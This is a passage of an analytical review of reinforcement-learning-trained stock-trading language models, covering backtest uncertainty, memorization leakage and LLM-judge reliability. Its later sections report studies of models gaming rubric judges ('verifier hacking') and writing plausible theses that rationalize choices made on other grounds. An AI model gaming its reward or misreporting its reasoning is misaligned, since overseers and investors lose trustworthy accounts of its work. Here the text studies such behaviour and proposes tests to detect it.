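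The standard deviation across seeds measures only part of the uncertainty. Sun and colleagues do not specify whether each seed is a new training run or a new set of answers from one trained model. If it is a new set of answers, the standard deviation leaves out differences between training runs. In either case, all five seeds are tested on the same four months. If technology shares happened to rise in that period, a model that tends to buy them would do well with every seed, and the standard deviation would stay small.

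Uncertainty about the market is much larger than the variation between seeds. A four-month Sharpe ratio has a standard error of about 1.7, while the deviations across seeds for the trained models in China are below 0.1. Comparing two models over the same days removes only some of the market's influence. If two American portfolios each have an annual volatility of 20% and their returns have a correlation of 0.9, the difference between their four-month returns has a standard deviation of 5.2 percentage points, almost twice the gate's lead over return-only training.

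*StockBench* (Chen, Yao and colleagues, 2025) had language models trade large American stocks for four months in 2025, with three seeds each. Kimi-K2, an open Chinese model, lost 4.6% when it could choose from five stocks, gained 3.2% with ten, gained 1.9% with 20 and lost 0.5% with 30. Its returns varied more with the number of stocks than between seeds, where the standard deviation was never above 1.7 points. The ten-stock profit, with a deviation of only 0.6 points, would have looked reliable on its own.

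The direction of the market had an even clearer effect. During the downturn from January to April 2025, every model did worse than a portfolio that held the same stocks throughout. During the recovery from May to August, every model did better than that portfolio, and GPT-OSS-120B went from last place to first. Sun and colleagues tested Trade-R1 only while both markets were rising, and they acknowledge that they have not tested it in a falling or unusually volatile market. Its lead over the index could also depend on rising markets.

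### How much of a backtest is memory

General-purpose models can also appear to forecast a past year such as 2022 very well without analyzing anything, because they may already remember what happened. In *Profit Mirage*, Li and colleagues asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Grok-3 2,000 questions about markets between January 2022 and June 2023, such as Nvidia's closing price on a particular day. The models averaged 85% on prices, where only answers within 1% earned full marks, 90% on price trends, and 93% on how stocks reacted to events.

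The researchers then ran five published trading systems with GPT-4o, whose training data end in October 2023. They chose two half-year periods in which the market rose by similar amounts, 13.8% in the middle of 2021 and 13.4% in the second half of 2024. The systems' returns were 50% to 72% lower in the later period, and their Sharpe ratios were 51% to 62% lower.

This is good evidence that backtests on periods the model remembers are too optimistic, but it does not measure how much of the drop was due to memory. Two periods can have the same total gain and still differ in which stocks rose and how steadily. A Sharpe ratio measured over half a year also has a standard error of about 1.4. The five systems share a base model and a market, so their results are not five independent confirmations. The introduction to *Profit Mirage* calls the later returns a statistical zero, but the systems kept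 28% to 50% of their earlier returns.

Another of its experiments changed the inputs, for example by removing an earnings report or replacing real prices with a random walk, and the systems still made the same prediction 69% to 82% of the time. Li and colleagues attribute this to memorized patterns, but a system that always recommends buying would make the same prediction 100% of the time without having memorized anything. The result does show that these systems often ignored their evidence, which is worrying for any model whose thesis is supposed to be based on it.

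### Longer tests and live tests

Li and colleagues developed FINSABER, a backtesting framework that covers two decades and includes companies that later disappeared from the market. They reran two earlier trading systems, FinMem and FinAgent, which use general-purpose models without training them on returns. Even over the original test period of October 2022 to April 2023, the reruns did not reproduce the reported results well. FinMem's reported gain on Tesla was 61.8%, but the rerun gained 19.9% with GPT-4o-mini and 5.3% with GPT-4o. On Microsoft, the reported gain was 23.3%, and the reruns ranged from a loss of 7.1% to a gain of 12.8%.

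The systems looked worse on a broader choice of stocks. Holding a total of 91 randomly selected stocks returned 6.7% a year with a Sharpe ratio of 0.32. On the same stocks, FinAgent returned 4.5% with a ratio of 0.09, and FinMem lost 0.1% with a ratio of −0.25. When the framework selected stocks that had recently risen, FinAgent earned more than holding them, 14.0% a year against 9.9%, but its Sharpe ratio was lower. Most of this period falls before GPT-4o's training cutoff, so the model's memory of it should have helped the systems, but they still did not beat holding the stocks on a risk-adjusted basis.

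Li and colleagues attribute the earlier optimism to short tests on a few famous companies. FinMem's original test covered six months and five stocks. The test of TradingAgents, a system by four of Trading-R1's authors, covered three months and three stocks. Trading-R1's test has the same weakness, covering three months and six securities. The FINSABER results show how easily a good result from such a short test can disappear, but they do not show that Trading-R1 would fail a longer test, because neither FinMem nor FinAgent was trained the way Trading-R1 was.

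StockBench uses prices from after the models' training cutoffs so that they can't rely on memorized prices. Its main test ran from March to June 2025 with 20 stocks. A passive portfolio holding equal amounts of all 20 returned 0.4%. According to the abstract, most models struggled to beat this, but in the results eight of 13 had higher returns, by 0.7 to 2.1 percentage points. Chen and colleagues did not include trading costs, which could remove some of that lead. All 13 models had smaller drawdowns than the passive portfolio. This may be partly because they started in cash, while the passive portfolio was fully invested from the first day.

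Language models handled falling markets badly in both FINSABER and StockBench, but the results for rising markets conflict. In FINSABER the models were too cautious and missed gains, while in StockBench they beat the passive portfolio. The trading systems, base models and periods all differ, so it is hard to tell which finding applies to a model like Trade-R1.

A live test is the surest protection against look-ahead leakage, because nobody knows the outcome when the model decides. *LiveTradeBench* (Yu, Li and You, 2025) gave 21 models live prices and news for 50 days. The models divided their money among 15 American stocks and funds or ten Polymarket contracts, and could also hold cash. Models that ranked high on LMArena, a leaderboard based on people's preferences between chatbot answers, did not necessarily trade better. The models also had distinct styles, and some took much more risk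 than others.

That result is a reason not to assume that a better writer is a better investor. But 50 days is even shorter than Trading-R1's backtest. If all 50 were trading days, the standard error of an annualized Sharpe ratio would be 2.2, so the test could easily miss a weak relationship between trading skill and general ability. The models in all these tests also date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may trade differently. Reducing the standard error to 0.5 would take four years of live trading, and developers would probably have replaced the model several times by then.

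## Whether the reasoning improves or only scores better

Adding a thesis score did not visibly change Trade-R1's returns, so any benefit would have to be in the theses themselves. The claim is that a hybrid reward keeps the written reasoning sound while the model is trained to increase returns. Sun and colleagues test this with a hallucination rate and the consistency score s, which is the mean of the judge model's three comparisons. The table gives averages for the test months, July to October 2025.

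| Model | China: consistency | China: hallucination | US: consistency | US: hallucination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained Qwen3-8B | 0.897 | 1.9% | 0.774 | 6.9% |
| Return-only | 0.437 | 22.5% | 0.659 | 14.1% |
| Fixed bonus | 0.956 | 0.4% | 0.758 | 9.2% |
| Gate | 0.974 | 0.1% | 0.777 | 8.0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0.543 | 20.8% | 0.585 | 21.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.818 | 5.6% | 0.768 | 5.6% |
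| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.575 | 5.3% | 0.471 | 37.1% |

In China, return-only training halves the consistency score and makes the hallucination rate twelve times as high. The damage is uneven. The return-only model's scores have a standard deviation of 0.35, compared with 0.29 for scores spread evenly between 0 and 1, so some of its theses must still be well supported while others have hardly any support.

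The gated model also started from the untrained model, so the gate prevented this damage rather than repairing it. In China, the gated model also scored higher than the untrained model. In the United States, it scored only 0.003 higher, and its hallucination rate was 1.1 points higher. Fifteen investment styles on about 87 trading days make about 1,300 prompts, so the standard errors of these two differences are roughly 0.012 and 0.7 points, and neither difference is distinguishable from zero. The return-only model's fall of 0.115 in the United States is about nine standard errors.

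Sun and colleagues don't define the hallucination rate. It is probably the average share of unsupported claims in a thesis, not the share of theses that contain one. If each thesis were counted as either hallucinated or not, the standard deviation would be 42% at a rate of 22.5%, but they report a standard deviation of 22.7%.

### What the consistency score can establish

Doubao-seed-1.8, the judge used in training, probably also produced the scores in the table, since Sun and colleagues mention no other judge and no check by human readers.

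This weakens the evidence for the hybrid models much more than the evidence against return-only training. The return-only model never trained on the judge's scores, so its low score is unlikely to be an artifact of training. (It might have learned to write so little that the judge found nothing to support, but the paper doesn't report the length of the reasoning.) The gated model trained to raise this score throughout, so its 0.974 could come from learning to reason from evidence or from learning which phrasings Doubao accepts.

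The American results fit the second explanation a little better. If the model had learned a general habit of checking claims against the briefing, at least part of the 0.077 gain in China should have carried over to the American market, but almost none did. However, the American briefings are in English and may be harder to reason from, and the gated model still scored well above the return-only model on them.

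The general-purpose models' scores are another reason for caution. The judge scored an untrained model with 8 billion parameters far higher than Claude 4 Sonnet on the consistency of its reasoning about Chinese stocks. Larger models may bring in background knowledge that is true but missing from the retrieved passages, and the judge may count it as unsupported. If so, the score partly measures how closely a thesis sticks to the briefing. In the American test, DeepSeek-R1 had the worst score and the highest hallucination rate but also the highest return.

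The gated model trained without the retrieval step earned lower returns, and the judge also rated its theses worse. Its consistency score was 0.807, compared with 0.974 for the model trained with retrieval, and its hallucination rate was 2.7%, compared with 0.1%. Sun and colleagues take this as support for retrieval, which is plausible, but they don't specify which judging method produced the 0.807. If it was the whole-prompt method, the gap may come from worse judging rather than worse theses. If it was the retrieval method, only the model trained with retrieval was graded by the method used in its training.

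Because their computing budget was limited, they stopped training at a preset step, before it had converged. They leave open whether a longer run would teach the model to get around the judge, a related risk they call "verifier hacking".

There is even less evidence on whether Trading-R1's reasoning improves, because Xiao and colleagues measure only trading results and report no hallucination rate before or after the evidence stage.

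A small human check would settle part of this. Suppose analysts grade 100 theses from the return-only model and 100 from the gated one without knowing which model wrote each, and their grades have a standard deviation of 0.3. The difference between the averages would have a standard error of 0.04, small enough to confirm or refute a gap near the 0.54 in the judge's scores for China. The analysts would need to check the figures as well as the style. *Large Language Models and Stock Investing* (2026) describes recurring errors in the data, interpretation and arithmetic behind recommendations that read plausibly, though it gives no error rates.

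### How models exploit a rubric

Trading-R0's tidy boilerplate was an early case of a finance model satisfying its rubric without doing the analysis. The best measurements of this problem come from medicine and science. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO to answer open-ended questions. The reward was the weighted share of yes-or-no criteria that a judge model marked as met. They trained with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and again with a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. Three frontier models from different companies then graded the same answers on the same criteria.

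Every 25 training steps, the researchers calculated what share of the criteria newly credited by the training judge all three frontier models rejected. With the weak judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science, so by the end the model was mostly learning how to get credit it had not earned. With the strong judge, the share stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend.

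The two judges made the same kinds of mistakes. Of 53,447 wrongly credited criteria, 36% had several parts and the answer met only some of them. In another 35%, the judge credited something the answer had not stated. In the remaining 29%, it accepted a related topic in place of the specific claim. A finance judge could easily do the same, for instance by crediting a discussion of debt when the criterion requires the debt's due date.

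A better judge did not solve the problem, because a model can also exploit the rubric. After a model was trained with the strong judge in medicine, frontier judges using the rubric preferred its answer on 85.8% of questions, but without the rubric they preferred the untrained model's answer on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, training improved completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

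Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the cause is the balance of the criteria. In their rubrics, 90.2% of the weight rewards an answer for including something and only 8.6% penalizes errors or unwanted content, so a longer answer with more claims tends to score higher. Their evidence for this is correlational, they had only one training run per setup, and their reference graders are language models too.

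Trading-R1's evidence reward belongs entirely to the first type, since it gives credit for the presence of an opinion, a quote and a source. Trade-R1 should be less exposed, because an extra false claim ought to lower the factuality score. How much less depends on Doubao's accuracy at grading theses, which nobody has published. In the medical and science experiments, the strong judge agreed with the frontier models on 92% of criteria, and the weak judge agreed on 83% and 76%.

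Developers can look for the turning point without a panel of judges. Mahmoud and colleagues had the model write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then measured how much less probable the same answers became when the rubric was removed. This gap narrows as the model learns the rubric's criteria. In all four main runs, it was narrowest within 100 steps of the peak in the frontier judges' scores. The training judge's score kept rising until the end of the run or close to it, so it did not show the turning point. Sun and colleagues could apply this method to Trade-R1 by putting the judge's three questions into the prompt, though a market reward would also change the model's answers.

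### Credit that survives deletion

Fan and Yoon (2026), in *MetaRubric*, examine a more basic failure, in which a judge credits missing content. In their example, a criterion requires the model to ask where a patient lives. The model only says that guidelines differ between regions, but the judge marks the criterion as met.

To measure how common this is, they took 1,000 answers to medical questions that had received credit for a criterion during training. GPT-5.5 edited each answer in two ways. One edit removed everything that met the criterion but kept the general statements. The other, a control, removed general statements but kept the required content. The judges then graded the edited answers.

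| Judge | Credit kept after removing the required content | Credit kept after removing general statements |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.0% | 93.1% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 69.8% | 95.0% |

For GPT-4o-mini, the presence of the required content made a difference of only 11 percentage points. Some of the edits may have left traces that deserved credit, so the true failure rate could be somewhat lower. Fan and Yoon also trained Qwen3-8B with each of these judges. The training reward rose while the scores from three stronger judges fell.

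The same test would work on Trade-R1, but it would have to delete text from the evidence. If a thesis says Webtoon beat its earnings forecast, a researcher could remove the sentence that supports this from the passages given to the judge, then have the judge score factuality again. If the score barely changes, the judge is grading how plausible the thesis sounds. The test needs a few thousand calls to the judge and no training.

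MetaRubric's remedy is to have the judge give three scores for each criterion and count only the lowest. The scores measure whether the answer meets the criterion, contains the required content and has support for it. In the earlier example of an invented reason, with scores of 0.1, 1.0 and 0.9, this rule would give 0.1, while Trade-R1's mean gives 0.67. Qwen3-4B trained with the full method reached 78.4% accuracy on a set of medical research questions, compared with 72.4% under ordinary GRPO. The three-score rule accounts for only part of such gains. Removing it, along with a related cap on unsupported answers, lowered scores on two other medical benchmarks by 1.2 and 2.6 points. These results come from single training runs.

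A grounding score can also rise because a model leaves claims out. *Loyal Agents* (2026), on training agents to protect the people they act for, reports that 90% to 99% of the trained models' reasoning was faithful to the evidence. The models also wrote fewer lines of reasoning, and part of the gain came from withholding poorly supported claims rather than finding support for them. Trade-R1's score could likewise go up when a model drops an invented revenue figure from an investment thesis, which is an improvement, or a tentative warning about a lawsuit, which leaves the reader worse informed.

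Reasoning scores can rise without any training. In *Multi-Agent Debate for Explainable Trading*, Huang, Alrassan and colleagues (2026) had several copies of GPT-5-mini choose stock portfolios for a quarter at a time, while GPT-5 scored their reasoning for logic, evidence, alternatives and causal claims. More detailed prompts raised the average score from 0.72 to 0.84. But those prompts contained the same standards for causal reasoning that the scorer applied, so the rise shows mainly that the model could follow instructions.

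Across 210 runs, the reasoning score had a correlation of 0.07 with the Sharpe ratio and 0.03 with the return. These results don't rule out a weak relationship, although Huang and colleagues conclude that their reasoning scores do not predict performance. If the runs were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the first correlation would be about −0.07 to 0.20, which easily includes the correlation of 0.04 that a criterion with a 0.5% edge would have. Many of the runs were not independent, because they shared the same quarters and stocks.

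### Supported reasons and real reasons

Suppose a model has learned that Nvidia usually goes up. Whatever briefing it gets, it decides to buy Nvidia, then collects the good news about the company and quotes it accurately. Every claim in the thesis has support, and the decision follows logically from the claims. All three of Trade-R1's scores would be high, even though the model didn't use the thesis to make the decision.

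A hybrid reward doesn't rule this out, and may even favor it. The return-based part rewards picks with high returns, however the model chose them, and the thesis score rewards text that agrees with the briefing and the pick. A model can do well on both by choosing from memory and explaining the choice from the documents. The gate removes the incentive to invent a justification, but a model can still use true facts to justify a choice it has already made. Trading-R1's supervised examples go further in this direction, because a planner that already had the recommendation wrote the reasoning to fit it.

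In the trace that Sun and colleagues print, one of the five picks suggests a gap between the stated reasons and the choice. The trace begins with a plan to choose the companies with the largest earnings surprises, and Anterix is fifth. The next list replaces Anterix with CoreWeave without explanation. A reason for dropping Anterix appears only later, when the trace notes that its sales missed forecasts and fell 7% over the year. Caribou Biosciences stays on the list even though its sales fell 23%, but those sales did beat forecasts. The briefing showed no earnings surprise for CoreWeave, only a sales forecast above expectations. This is a single trace, and Sun and colleagues don't say which version of the model produced it.

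Controlled changes to the evidence can show more. A tester could alter the briefing so that Webtoon reports a loss of $0.40 a share instead of a profit of $0.07, and compare the new output with the old:

| Decision | Thesis | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Changes | Discusses the loss | The evidence affected the decision, possibly through the stated reason |
| Changes | Doesn't mention the loss | The evidence affected the decision, but the thesis hides it |
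| Stays "buy" | Finds other reasons | The model had chosen the stock on other grounds |
| Stays "buy" | Still reports a profit | The model did not read the evidence or relied on memory |

Because the model samples its answers, one comparison means little. If it recommends Webtoon in 16 of 20 answers to the original briefing and 4 of 20 after the change, the earnings mattered. If the count drops only to 15, they probably didn't. The tester should also change something irrelevant, such as a detail about another company, to see how much the count moves anyway.

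The first row still leaves a doubt, because the earnings could have influenced the decision directly, with the written reasoning as a by-product. To test the reasoning itself, one would leave the briefing alone, edit the model's text to say that Webtoon missed its forecast, and let the model continue from there. If it still ends with "buy", the sentence had little influence. (A careful model might notice the contradiction with the briefing and correct it, which the tester would have to count separately.)

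Sun and colleagues report neither test. Running both tests on the return-only and gated models would be especially useful. If the two models respond equally little to altered earnings, the gate improved the explanations but did not change how the model picks stocks. The 15 investment styles in their existing data allow a rougher check. If a dividend investor and a turnaround specialist keep choosing the same five stocks, the style-specific arguments are probably not what selects them.

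### Tests on finance models

The finance studies that come closest alter the evidence and record the decision, but don't edit the written reasoning. In one of them, *Profit Mirage*, Li and colleagues changed the inputs and found that most predictions stayed the same. Even when the prediction didn't change, the trading systems' confidence moved by an average of 0.13 for FinMem and 0.30 for TradingAgents. A test that records only "buy" or "sell" will miss this effect.

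*Your AI, Not Your View* (Lee, Lee et al., 2025) tested how models choose when the evidence conflicts. Gemini 2.5 Pro invented arguments for buying and selling 427 large American stocks, each predicting a 5% price move. Six other models then received equal numbers of buy and sell arguments and chose a side ten times for each stock. The preference score is the difference between the number of "buy" and "sell" answers, divided by ten. Random choices would average 0.25. GPT-4.1 scored between 0.34 and 0.48 depending on the industry, while Llama 4 Scout scored between 0.75 and 0.96, so it nearly always chose the same side for a given stock.

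The researchers then strengthened the case against each model's preference. Given only contrary arguments, all six models reversed their decisions almost every time, so they were responding to the evidence. Reversals became much rarer once the prompt also included some supporting arguments, even though there were still more contrary ones. In another test, each side had the same number of arguments, but the contrary ones predicted a 15% move and the supporting ones 5%. Most models still reversed less than 60% of the time.

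A model that already preferred one side could write a well-grounded thesis for it, because a real briefing usually includes some support for both. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment's arguments are artificial and that a reasoning model might simply add up the stated percentages. The results therefore may not apply to Trade-R1, whose base model does reason before it answers.

Yu and colleagues found that delaying their agents' trades in live markets worsened performance, which suggests that the decisions depended on current information. They also had a second model label whether each explanation mentioned prices, news or existing holdings. These labels show what the agents wrote about, but an agent can mention the news without using it. For example, *Representation Signatures and Risk-Feedback Alignment in LLM Trading Agents* (2026) reports that placebo feedback could make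 trading agents sound more aware of risk without grounding their decisions in the risk limits.

One way around the problem is to have a conventional statistical model make the prediction instead of the language model. Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026) do this in *Reasoning Externalization for Faithful Large Language Model Narratives of Stock Return Predictions*. They calculate how much the statistical model relies on each input, and the language model only describes those calculations. When a program also worked out the numerical changes and relationships beforehand, the faithfulness score of Qwen3-32B's text rose from 0.696 to 0.996. This score has a firm basis because the text can be compared with a known calculation.

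Even so, the automatic score did not capture everything readers valued. Adding comparable periods from market history did not improve faithfulness, but people rated the resulting text as more useful. The design also gives up a goal of Trading-R1 and Trade-R1, which is for writing the thesis to help the model make a better decision.
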